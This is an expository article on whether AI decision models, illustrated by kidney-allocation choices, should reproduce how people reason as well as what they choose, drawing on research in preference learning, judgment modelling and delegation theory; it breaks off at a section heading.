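# Matching how people decide, and not only what they choose, as a requirement for AI decision models

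## What the claim says, and how decision models are built and scored

A decision model is a computational model that takes the facts of a case and returns the choice a particular person or institution would make. Engineers fit such models to records of human choices and build them into systems that advise people or act for them, in areas such as healthcare, self-driving cars and the allocation of scarce resources. They usually judge a model by how often its choices match those of the person it models. A group of researchers in computer science, philosophy and social science argues that, where the stakes are high, the model should also reach its choices in something like the way the person does.

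*Position*, a 2026 paper by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a physician who must decide which dying patient receives an available kidney. Her hospital requires her to let an AI decide for her, but she can choose between two systems of comparable accuracy. One decides as she would when calm and rested. The other makes similar decisions by a mechanism she understands but finds foreign. Keswani and colleagues expect many people in her place to prefer the first.

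In the two companion stories, about a literary editor and a manager of a family's investments, the rival AI is opaque. An editor who turned it down might object only to the opacity. The physician can understand both of her systems, so the difference between them is whether the reasoning is hers. The claim requires that comparison, but much of the evidence people cite about it compares something else.

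### From choices to a score

Preference elicitation means asking people to make choices, often between two options, to fit a decision model to those choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that show participants two patients and ask which of them should get a kidney. In one of the two studies it draws on, four features describe each patient: number of dependents, years of life the transplant would add, alcoholic drinks per day, and crimes committed. Each answer becomes a row of data containing both patients' features and a 1 or 0 for the choice.

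The modeller then picks a model class, the set of formulas from which a learning method will select the best fit. Linear models are the simplest common choice. They multiply each feature by a weight and add the results to get the option's utility. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent. Patient 1 would gain 10 years and has two dependents, so the utility is 2. Patient 2 would gain 5 years and has one dependent, so the utility is 1.

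People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the model has to turn utilities into a probability. The usual device is a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u1 − u2)))

Here u1 and u2 are the two utilities. The gap between our patients is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model gives patient 1 a 1/1.37, or 73%, chance of getting the kidney. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both utilities would change nothing, because only the gap matters.

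Fitting estimates the unknown weights from the known choices. For each row, the learning method computes the probability that the current weights assign to the choice the person actually made. The penalty for that row is minus the logarithm of this probability. In our example, the penalty is 0.31 if the participant chose patient 1 and 1.31 if she chose patient 2. The method adjusts the weights until the total penalty stops falling. With linear utilities, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two patients.

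Chatbot training uses the same formula, in a preference model that learns to rank answers from annotators' comparisons. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the formula to longer lists and reduces to Bradley-Terry when the list has two items.

Modellers score a model on data held back from training. Cousins and colleagues fit a separate model to each participant because moral judgments differ considerably between people. They train it on 70% of that person's answers, test it on the other 30%, and repeat this 20 times. Predictive accuracy is the share of unseen cases in which the model's choice matches the person's. Any probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction for patient 1, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same.

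In the four-feature study, which had 15 participants, a logistic model averaged 0.90 on this measure and a neural network 0.89. The two models compute their predictions very differently, and the two scores don't show which of them, if either, resembles how the participants decided.

The field settled on choices alone for a practical reason. Keswani and colleagues point out that people find it easier to choose than to choose and explain, and easy tasks produce large datasets. The Moral Machine, an online experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars, gathered millions of judgments from hundreds of thousands of people.

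### Outcome, process, interpretability and explanation

Outcome alignment is agreement between a model's choices and a person's choices, and predictive accuracy is the usual measure of it. Process alignment is agreement between the way a model reaches its choices and the way a person does. (Some authors call this cognitive alignment or cognitive faithfulness.)

A model can match a person's choice in a given case without matching how she made it. Suppose the physician cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, as some participants in kidney interviews described. Both of our patients have dependents, so this feature doesn't affect her choice between them. Only the life-years matter, so the utility gap falls to 0.5 and the probability that she chooses patient 1 is 0.62. The linear model's probability was 0.73. Both probabilities favour patient 1, so the accuracy score counts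 a match, even though the linear model gave patient 1 credit for a second dependent and the physician would not have.

Interpretability, by contrast, concerns whether a reader can follow how a model works, regardless of how the reader would decide. The linear model above is very easy to interpret because it has only two weights, but it still misdescribes how the physician decides. Conversely, Cousins and colleagues note that a neural network might learn a threshold rule like hers from the data but store it in a form that no one can read. The network would then have some process alignment, but she couldn't confirm it.

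An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the decision. A system can faithfully explain a calculation no physician would make. An unfaithful explanation in familiar clinical language is more troublesome, because to the user it looks just like process alignment. Keswani and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Fazl Barez and others found that the step-by-step reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation behind the answer. Keswani and colleagues treat the inability to verify explanations as one obstacle, and foreign reasoning, where the explanation is true but the user does not think that way, as another.

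However, their own definition of a cognitively aligned AI combines several of these properties. The AI must be accurate, reason similarly to its user, and faithfully communicate its reasoning. If people say they want such a system, that alone doesn't show which of these properties they want.

### An older use of the term

"Process alignment" already had another meaning. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the user's ability to control or influence how an AI system produces a result. In a traditional program the user picks each operation, but with generative AI the user describes a result and the system determines how to produce it. The paper adds that control is of little use unless the user can also observe and audit what the system does. A coding assistant that states which libraries it will use offers some process alignment in this sense, as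 does an image generator that lets the user swap one prompt for another partway through.

Terry and colleagues call the difference between human and machine methods the Process Gulf. Their example is the diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise, as no painter does. They propose to bridge the gulf by giving users controls, such as a "surrogate process", a simplified and editable stand-in for what the system really does. For example, a user might correct a plain-language outline before the system regenerates its code. This would not satisfy Cousins and colleagues, who want the model's own steps to resemble the person's. A model that copied the physician's rule exactly but gave her no way to inspect or adjust it would meet Cousins and colleagues' standard but not Terry and colleagues'.

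The older sense of "process alignment" is still used. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) counts a model as failing process alignment when users cannot steer how it reaches an answer. Results about user control therefore cannot be applied to the claim about human-like reasoning just because both are called process alignment.

### The claim and its four citations

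Cousins and colleagues state the claim in their review of earlier work, writing that the usability of learned models in real settings "relies on both their predictive accuracy and ...". By alignment they mean matching the process by which people decide, and they treat it as a condition in addition to accuracy. The phrase could also describe a model that only copies people's choices, but accuracy already covers that, and they object in the next sentence that most earlier modelling work is agnostic about whether it captures the human process.

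Cousins and colleagues cite four works in support, and the support is uneven. Mukherjee and colleagues study which lists of candidate answers to show annotators, given a limited budget of questions, so that the fitted model ranks the answers in every list well. They assume that an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features with unknown weights, and they measure failure by counting pairs of answers in the wrong order. They prove that when annotators score each answer directly, the largest squared prediction error over the lists shrinks roughly as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of questions asked. The objective doesn't measure whether the model reasons as the annotators do, so a model that reasons differently could score just as well. The paper supports the half of the sentence about accuracy, but it relies on the kind of linear assumption that Cousins and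 colleagues criticise.

The second citation is a literature review, *What Is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?* (Capel and Brereton, 2023), which surveys the peer-reviewed research that uses the phrase "human-centered AI". According to its abstract, the review finds considerable ambiguity about what the phrase means, maps that research, and offers a new definition. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) lists the four clusters on the map: explainable and interpretable AI, approaches to design and evaluation, human teaming with AI, and ethical AI. The review establishes that many researchers care about the people affected by AI, but it is hard to see how a map of a field could establish that a model becomes unusable when its process differs from its user's.

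The remaining two bear more closely on the claim. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study led by Vijay Keswani, warns that model classes which miss how people make moral decisions can make an AI less reliable and accurate, and then less trusted. Cousins and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha on AI-assisted bail decisions for the point that people expect an AI to justify its decisions much as a human would. But both studies concern what people say and expect, and neither shows that a working system failed because it reasoned differently from people.

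### What "usable" could mean

Part of the difficulty is the word "usable", which can stand for several things that need different evidence.

It can mean that users can check the model. Kidney allocation has no ground truth, because no later event reveals which patient should have received the kidney. Cousins and colleagues argue that if the outcome cannot validate the model, someone has to understand and evaluate how it decides. A researcher could test whether users can do this by giving them fitted models with planted faults and counting how many they find. Users might find the faults even in a readable model that reasons differently from people, in which case interpretability would be sufficient. Keswani and colleagues suspect that people follow familiar reasoning more easily, but they concede that no one has tested this directly, and Cousins and colleagues leave user studies of their models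 to future work.

It can mean that users will let the model decide on their behalf. This sense matters most to Keswani and colleagues, who see reasoning unlike users' own as a barrier to adoption, however accurate the system is. The natural test is to let people delegate a decision and vary only how closely the system's reasoning resembles theirs. Keswani and colleagues say they want systems on which users are "both willing and justified to rely". A positive result would show only that users are willing, because people may gladly delegate to a system that shares their mistakes.

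Or it can mean that the model stays accurate on new kinds of case, which does not depend on users' opinions at all. Cousins and colleagues warn that a model may err wherever its class cannot express the computation behind a person's choice. Suppose the earlier linear model, which adds 0.5 per dependent, was trained only on patients with at most two dependents. It must now choose between a patient with eight dependents and a patient with one dependent who would gain 20 more years of life. The model scores the eight dependents at 4 and the second patient's advantages at 2.5, so it favours the first with probability 0.82. The physician, who counts dependents only as none or some, favours the second with probability 0.88. Testing on a random 30% of the original data would not reveal this disagreement, because no patient in those data has more than two dependents. A researcher has to train on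 one kind of case and test on another to find it.

### Where the requirement applies

The sentence from Cousins and colleagues states no limits on the claim, but they add some later. They say that predicting behaviour accurately, without simulating how people decide, may be sufficient in online recommender systems. They call cognitively faithful models "desirable" in high-stakes areas such as healthcare and sentencing, "preferable" where there is no ground truth, and "essential" for any use of AI in moral domains.

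Keswani and colleagues add weather prediction and debugging code as tasks where people may not care how an equally accurate AI reasons. They also acknowledge that some people distrust human reasoning enough to prefer a machine that reasons differently, and that a dramatic advantage in accuracy could be reason enough to prefer one system over another.

These exceptions are made for different reasons. A forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, and repaired code can be run, while a poor film recommendation only wastes an evening. High-stakes decisions often lack a ground truth, but some have one. A skin cancer diagnosis is as serious as most decisions get, and a biopsy can confirm or refute it. The argument from checking is much weaker there, because a hospital can count errors. The remaining questions are whether doctors will delegate to the system and whether it works on unfamiliar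 patients.

The 2026 position is also weaker than the 2025 sentence. Keswani and colleagues say that cognitively aligned AI may be the only kind some individuals, organisations or governments will trust to stand in for them, and that the field should be able to serve those who want it. That could be true even if most people were indifferent. Keswani and colleagues also deny that such AI is always best when stakes are high, and say that process alignment alone would not justify using AI in medical triage or military decisions.

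Their opponents think trust should depend on results. They quote Hans Korteling and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that trust in AI "should be primarily based on its objective performance". They can accept that people like familiar reasoning and still deny that this preference should decide which system a hospital buys. The disagreement is sharpest where there is no agreed measure of performance, because a hospital can then do little with the advice to go by performance.

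### Kidney allocation as the test case

Kidney allocation is one such place, and it recurs throughout this literature. Hospitals already use computational systems to match donors with patients and to estimate how much a transplant would help a patient. Choosing between two patients fits the pairwise format, and the choice involves both medical facts, such as years of life gained, and moral questions on which people disagree, such as whether a patient's drinking should count. However, the physician in the opening case is hypothetical, and the 20 people in the 2025 interviews came from the general public, whether or not they had any experience of kidney allocation.

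Much of the direct argument also comes from one network of authors. Vijay Keswani, Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong all co-wrote the interview study, the 2025 modelling paper, the 2026 position paper and the 2024 paper that supplied the kidney choices for the modelling. The modelling paper uses the interviews as evidence, and the position paper uses both. The modelling and position papers each had authors supported by OpenAI and Duke University. Because the papers share data, a test case and a point of view, their agreement adds little, and results from other groups deserve more weight. Such overlap is ordinary in a research programme and is no reason to doubt any single result.

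## Why the same choices can come from different rules

Suppose the physician from the opening case gives each kidney to the patient with more points. Under her rule, Rule A, a patient gets 2 points for having any dependents and 1 point for a high gain in life years. An engineer fits a decision model to her past choices and gets Rule B, which gives 2 points for each dependent and 1 point for a high gain.

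Patients with no dependents or one dependent score the same under both rules, so the physician and the model agree on every pair of them. They disagree about this pair:

| Patient | Points under Rule A | Points under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Two dependents, low gain | 2 | 4 |
| One dependent, high gain | 3 | 3 |

The physician gives the kidney to the patient with one dependent, and the model gives it to the patient with two. If 5 of 100 test pairs look like this and the other 95 involve only patients with no dependents or one, the model's predictive accuracy is 95%. At a hospital where every pair looks like this, the same model's accuracy is 0%.

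A perfect copy of Rule A might also score 95%. If the physician was tired and broke her own rule in 5 of the 100 cases, the copy would miss those 5. A model with the right rule and a model with the wrong one can therefore get the same score.

The training data may not show which rule the physician uses either. If 5% of pairs are revealing and she answers 40 questions, there is a 13% chance that she never sees a revealing pair. If only 1% are revealing, the chance is 67%. Without a revealing pair in the data, both rules fit equally well, and the result depends on the engineer's choice of model class. A linear model that takes the number of dependents as its input can express Rule B but not Rule A, so the engineer would get Rule B however well the model seemed to fit.

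### Equations for expert judgment

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to describe experts' judgments with equations. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) proposed representing how each clinician turns test scores and symptoms into a diagnosis with a formula, most simply a weighted sum of the available information. Hoffman expected some clinicians to need other formulas, because increases in a score past some arbitrary value might not matter to them, just as additional dependents past a certain number don't matter to the physician.

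The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where a paramorph is a crystal whose internal structure has changed while its chemical composition has stayed the same. Psychologists still use Hoffman's term for a model that reproduces a judge's output without describing how the judge produced it.

Hoffman's own standard was looser than that usage suggests. He set aside private experience because no one can observe it, and brain measurements because they had so far explained little about thinking. He defined a mental process as a mathematical relationship between information and judgment, "a set of intervening variables, nothing more". By this definition, a formula adequately describes a process if it predicts the judgments well, although he added that simplicity, generality and testability also matter. Rule B would pass the prediction test at any hospital where no patient has two dependents.

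He was more cautious about inferring a judge's priorities from the weights. In his example, a clinician's judgments correlate 0.4 with one test score and not at all with a second, while the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the first score a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.566. The second score gets a weight because it cancels out the part of the first that is unrelated to the judgments, and it would get the same weight even if the clinician had never seen it.

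Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each score's weight by the score's correlation with the judgments and divide the result by the share of variance the whole equation explains, which is 0.32 here. The useful score then gets 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.32 = 1, and the useless one gets 0. But if no patient in the records has more than one dependent, "any dependents" and "number of dependents" are the same column of numbers, and the engineer can't tell them apart by reweighting.

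Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay on economic method that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas of mechanics, so a theory that assumes he knows them predicts his shots well, even though he has never learned them. Friedman thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they calculated how to maximise their returns.

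The view that accuracy is enough descends from this argument, which is a good one for anyone who only needs a forecast. But the physics of billiards is the same in every game, while a physician's patients may differ. An as-if model of the physician works only while her patients stay within the range where the two rules lead to the same choices. Friedman's test of predictive accuracy also no longer favours the theories he was defending. Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning now outperforms classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes and choices under uncertainty, although she adds that this accuracy has a drawback.

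The best-known evidence for crude models comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict some outcome, such as a graduate student's grades, while an improper one uses weights chosen another way, such as making them all equal. Both kinds beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes from numerical information, and Dawes found equal weights "quite robust" for such predictions.

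Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. In one dataset, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the opposite. The formula was therefore right about 40 of the 42 couples, although they presumably did not use it to work out how they felt.

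Different rules can lead to the same choices largely because formulas that weight the same cues differently often give similar results. If two cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the results of a formula with weights of 2 and 1 correlate at about 0.95 with those of a formula with equal weights. If the cues themselves correlate at 0.5, as real cues often do, the figure rises to 0.98. Getting the weights wrong therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, provided each cue counts in the right direction. It is also hard to infer the weights from a person's judgments, because a judge who counts one cue double will rank most cases much as a judge who counts both equally would.

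Dawes compared how well formulas and clinicians predict an outcome, while Hoffman used formulas to predict the clinicians' judgments. Where there is an outcome to check, Dawes's result gives a hospital a reason to replace its experts with a formula and ignore how they think. Kidney allocation has no such outcome, so a formula can't be shown to outperform the physician in this way.

Choices can still be evidence against a description of how someone decides, even when they can't establish one. Much of the research on linear models of judgment relied on data Paul Meehl had collected, in which clinicians judged mental disorder from personality-test profiles. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed these judgments with formulas that also accounted for how widely the scores within a profile were scattered. These formulas fitted better than the linear model, and the departures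 from linearity formed patterns that made psychological sense.

### What a person wants and where she errs

Besides the physician's rule, a hospital might want to know which of her choices express her values and which are mistakes. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls a model that predicts choices from preferences a "forward model" and one that infers preferences from choices an "inverse model". In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer an agent's reward function, a numerical statement of what it wants, from what it does.

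This inference is ambiguous even when the agent makes no mistakes, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, as *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (2022) explains. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward changes no decision. Some disappears when researchers watch the agent in more environments, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a kind that remains even then.

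"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all her reasoning, good and bad. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, a list of what she does in every situation, so that p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her make more choices would add nothing.

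The observer still cannot work out R, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. Suppose the physician always favours patients with dependents. She may want to help families and be good at it. She may want nothing in particular and choose this way out of habit. Or she may want families to suffer and choose wrongly every time. If (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because −p pursues the opposite of the reward function it is given and the two minus signs cancel.

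A machine that acts on the wrong account of the physician's behaviour could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the value lost by not following the best policy. For any policy the machine adopts, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with the physician's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that simplicity gives no formal reason to reject the malicious but incompetent physician, though most people would dismiss that account as needlessly complicated. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Every account has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The habit account adds almost nothing to the policy, so it is about as short as an account can be. The malicious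 account adds only two minus signs to the sensible one. A preference for short programs therefore favours the habit account over most others but barely separates the sensible account from the malicious one.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a reasonable language, one that can express operations such as negation briefly. Second, their claim that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. They support it by pointing to how much detail a full account of human error would need. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to state by how much. But the problem of the minus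 signs does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible account were the shortest, its mirror image would be about as short.

People often infer each other's wishes correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These normative assumptions, as they call them, cannot be inferred from observed behaviour.

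The Bradley-Terry formula already contains such an assumption, that a person's errors are random and become rarer as the gap between two options grows. Armstrong and Mindermann call this noisy rationality, and they warn that it gives wrong results when errors are systematic. If the physician neglects life years whenever she is tired, the fitted model will give life years a low weight, as though she cared little about them.

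This matters only to a hospital that wants to separate her values from her lapses. If it wants to reproduce her choices, including the lapses, it only needs to know the policy.

### The inversion problem

Developers of commercial systems face this difficulty too. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so she buys only small bags. The pantry gradually replaces them with large ones, because she eats whatever is there. It predicts what she will eat accurately and keeps milk in stock, but she eats a lot more Doritos than she wants to and has mixed feelings about the pantry.

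They define an inversion problem as one in which the goal concerns a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure, so it has to be inferred from the behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long each sound takes to return, and needs physics to convert that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Timing more echoes would not remove the need to know that speed. Inferring a mental state from behavioural data requires psychology in the same way.

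Kleinberg and colleagues give the medical example of a system that reads X-rays. Developers usually train such a system on radiologists' diagnoses and test it on whether it predicts new ones. But a diagnosis made at the end of a long shift may not reflect what the radiologist knows. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no algorithm for automating medical judgment that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically do not record how long the doctor had been working.

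They also cast doubt on some apparent ground truths. A biopsy result is often a pathologist's reading of a sample, which is subject to human error. That weakens the suggestion that hospitals can simply count errors in diagnosing skin cancer. The biopsy is still a useful check, because it is a separate and better-informed judgment than a glance at the skin.

Their most direct evidence comes from an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for American users, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the auditors controlled for interest in the content. When asked, users valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. The auditors did not find the same pattern in friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed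 to increase the bias. These results are consistent with the feed having learned from quick, automatic reactions that users would not endorse.

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that they have no similar direct evidence for the automation of expert judgment, but they cite research on knee pain in which clinicians were more likely to miss physical problems in Black and low-income patients. A system that learned from those clinicians' judgments would repeat the pattern.

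Their argument only partly supports the claim about human-like reasoning. They think developers must understand how people decide, because otherwise nobody can tell expertise from fatigue. But they want the fatigue removed, so a system that reproduced how the radiologist decides at the end of a shift would fail by their standard.

### Would more varied choices be enough?

Someone who defends accuracy as the standard can reply that all these difficulties come from too little data, and that a better test set would fix them without anyone having to examine how people reason. This is correct for Rules A and B. One question about the patients in the table, or a few if the physician is inconsistent, would show which rule she uses.

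Telling rules apart is harder when the engineer doesn't know which rules to consider. If patients differ on four features with five levels each, there are 625 possible patients and 195,000 possible pairs. No physician will answer that many questions, so the model must predict the remaining answers, and its predictions depend on the model class. The engineer can use knowledge of how people decide to choose a good class. The engineer can also try several classes and test each on cases chosen to be unlike the training data, which doesn't require a view about psychology.

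But some different rules give the same answer to every possible question. Under Rule C, if only one patient has dependents, that patient gets the kidney; otherwise, the patient with the higher gain gets it. Rule C involves no points or adding up, yet it agrees with Rule A on every pair, because Rule A gives 2 points for dependents and only 1 for a high gain, so the gain can never outweigh dependents. A physician who weighs everything under Rule A would therefore always make the same choices as one who follows Rule C and often stops after one fact.

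Rules A and C choose the same patient in every pair that the hospital's current form can describe, but they can disagree if the form changes. Suppose the hospital adds a third category, a very high gain, and the physician who uses Rule A gives it 3 points. She now prefers a patient with no dependents and a very high gain (3 points) to one with dependents and a low gain (2 points). The physician who uses Rule C still chooses the patient with dependents. Knowing how each physician decides would have helped the hospital predict this disagreement before it had any data on the new category. If the form never changes, the difference between the rules matters only to people who care about the reasons for a decision as well as the result.

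More varied data don't separate values from errors either. A hospital could record the physician's hours and find that she gives less weight to life years at the end of a shift. The data would show two patterns of choice. Few people would dispute that the tired pattern is the mistaken one, but that judgment is a normative assumption.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that clicking on an article is fairly automatic, while reading it to the end is more deliberate, so a company can compare the two to measure how bias changes as people deliberate more. But the company still has no record of fully deliberate choices. To extrapolate to them, it needs a mathematical model of whether the trend flattens or steepens beyond the data. Kleinberg and colleagues say psychology rarely supplies models that precise and that, to their knowledge, no formal technique yet combines such models with machine learning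 to solve inversion problems.

### Watching people decide

Psychologists have long collected other kinds of evidence, which they call process tracing. An information board, for example, hides each fact behind a closed box on a screen, and the participant opens the boxes she wants to read. The two physicians may open different boxes even when they make the same choice. If only one patient in a pair has dependents, the physician who follows Rule C can open the two boxes about dependents and stop. The physician who adds up points will also open the boxes about life years, at least until she notices that they never change her answer.

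John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson used an information board in 1988 to study how people choose between gambles under time pressure. People worked faster and read more selectively, and under severe pressure they shifted towards comparing the gambles one attribute at a time. This makes it hard to copy a single process by which a person decides, because a deadline changed the process.

A later dispute shows why good predictions of choice did not satisfy these researchers. In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, a rule by which people compare two gambles on one attribute at a time and stop at the first difference that is large enough. It predicted the majority choice well. In 2008 Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested it with an information board. Participants often moved back and forth between a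 prize and its probability, as they would if they were weighing one by the other. People following the heuristic would have no reason to do this. Cousins and colleagues cite the 2006 paper among their evidence that people rely on decision rules, so the objection also applies to part of their evidence.

Eye tracking records what people look at without making them click, so it interferes less. Eye-tracking studies have also measured people's habit of looking at high-ranking search results first and stopping early, which is part of why they click on those results. Engineers call this position bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues report that ranking algorithms improved once engineers allowed for it. But eye tracking doesn't measure how much weight people give to what they see. A physician might read about a patient's drinking and deliberately ignore it.

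Response times are easy to record but also easy to misread. Rule C predicts quick answers when only one patient has dependents. A physician who adds up points may also answer those pairs quickly, because the scores are usually far apart and people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. The two rules predict different response times when a patient with dependents and a low gain, who scores 2 points, is paired with a patient with no dependents and a high gain, who scores 1. Because the scores are close, the physician who adds points should be slow, while one who follows Rule C should be no slower than usual.

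In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they decide. If a participant said "She has children, so her", that would be good evidence for Rule C. However, people may leave out steps they are unaware of, and being asked to speak may change how they decide. Harford's couples illustrate how observing oneself can affect a decision, since one woman decided to file for divorce after counting how often she and her husband had sex and argued. Hoffman's deeper objection was that when an observer and a subject agree about inner experience, they can only be agreeing about words.

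Researchers can also change one feature and hold everything else fixed. For example, suppose two patients each have one dependent, and one patient has a low gain while the other has a high gain. Rules A and B both favour the high-gain patient. If the low-gain patient is then given a second dependent, the choice flips under Rule B but not under Rule A. This is the most efficient way to separate A from B, but it cannot separate A from C because the only evidence is still which patient is chosen.

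With a machine, an engineer can sometimes read the program as well. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why this helps. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confident play that his cards are better, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Her choice in that hand fits both explanations. If she were running a program, an engineer could look for the line that estimates her chance of winning and see whether she calls when it is high or when it is low.

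Even this works only if the parts of the program match their names, and human brains have no labelled parts. A test of process alignment needs evidence about both the machine and the person, and the evidence about the person will usually be weaker.

### How much agreement delegation requires

A hospital may have to decide whether to delegate long before anyone knows how its physicians think. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a rational person, the principal, should let an agent choose for her. The principal is unsure about the agent's beliefs and values, and the paper assumes that both maximise expected utility.

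They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and differs only in its beliefs. A theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues gives the condition under which she should be willing to hand over any decision whatever. She must totally trust the agent, which means that

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. If she learned that the agent expects a transplant to add at least ten years, she would have to expect at least ten years herself, and the same would have to hold for everything else the agent might estimate.

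Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter result for cases where values may differ too. A principal will be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that she would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. This requires nearly perfect alignment. The proof assumes some technical conditions, notably that the range of possible decisions is rich enough to expose any disagreement.

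Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires much less. In one example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She considers the adviser far too timid, because an estimate of 60% would make her sure it will rain and an estimate of 40% would make her sure it won't.

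At a price of 50 cents, the adviser buys the bet only when rain is coming, so she expects to gain 25 cents on average by delegating and to break even on her own. At 90 cents, neither she nor the adviser would buy. Whatever the price, she expects to do at least as well by delegating. But if she heard the adviser say 60%, she would want the bet at 90 cents, and the adviser would still refuse it. She can therefore rationally delegate all of these bets, even though she would sometimes overrule the adviser if she heard the forecast.

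An agent may also be worth using because it has better options. Herrmann and colleagues describe two people with identical beliefs, values and decision rules. Each is given a box at random and can open it or leave it. The first person's box comes from a set of three, and the second's comes from the same three plus two others that are more valuable. Both open any box that they don't expect to lose money on, which earns the first an average of about 0.67 per draw and the second 1.9. The first should therefore let the second act for her, even though they make decisions in the same way. The gap is large enough that she should do so even if he charged a modest fee or his values differed slightly from hers.

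Likewise, a hospital can safely use Rule B for kidney decisions if it delegates only pairs in which each patient has at most one dependent, even though the rule misdescribes how the physician decides. If it delegates every pair, it needs a model that also matches her choices when patients have two or more dependents. Evidence about how she decides is one way to gain confidence that a model will do so.

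But the theorems concern beliefs and preferences and do not specify the steps of reasoning. A machine that used Rule C would make the same choice as the physician who uses Rule A on every pair the hospital's form can describe, without adding up a score. Anyone who thinks the machine still falls short needs a reason other than its choices.

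## What people report about how they decide and what they want from AI

The easiest way to learn how a physician decides is to ask her. She might say that she ignores a patient's number of dependents, which an engineer could otherwise discover only by showing her the right pairs of patients. Researchers have also asked people whether they would want an AI to reason as they do. Advocates of process alignment rely on both kinds of answer.

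### Twenty people choose between kidney patients

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports on interviews held between January and July 2024, in which 20 people in the United States discussed who should get a kidney. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The oldest participant who gave an age was 53, and the group leaned liberal, averaging 2.3 on a seven-point scale of social views, where 1 meant extremely liberal.

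The interviewers asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules, and to say which facts about a patient should count. They then showed the participant three pairs of patients and asked them to choose one patient from each pair and explain why. The patients in the first pair differed only in two features that the participant had called relevant, and each patient was better on one of them. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone and described each patient by six features: life years gained, dependents, obesity, weekly work hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. The researchers picked these two pairs because people in an earlier study had found them hard and had often changed their answers. The new participants were also divided, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in the second pair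 and 12 in the third.

Two researchers separately labelled the transcripts, marking both what participants said and what it seemed to imply. The team then grouped the labels into themes. This method, reflexive thematic analysis, doesn't use a fixed codebook, so the counts partly reflect the researchers' interpretation.

### The rules they described

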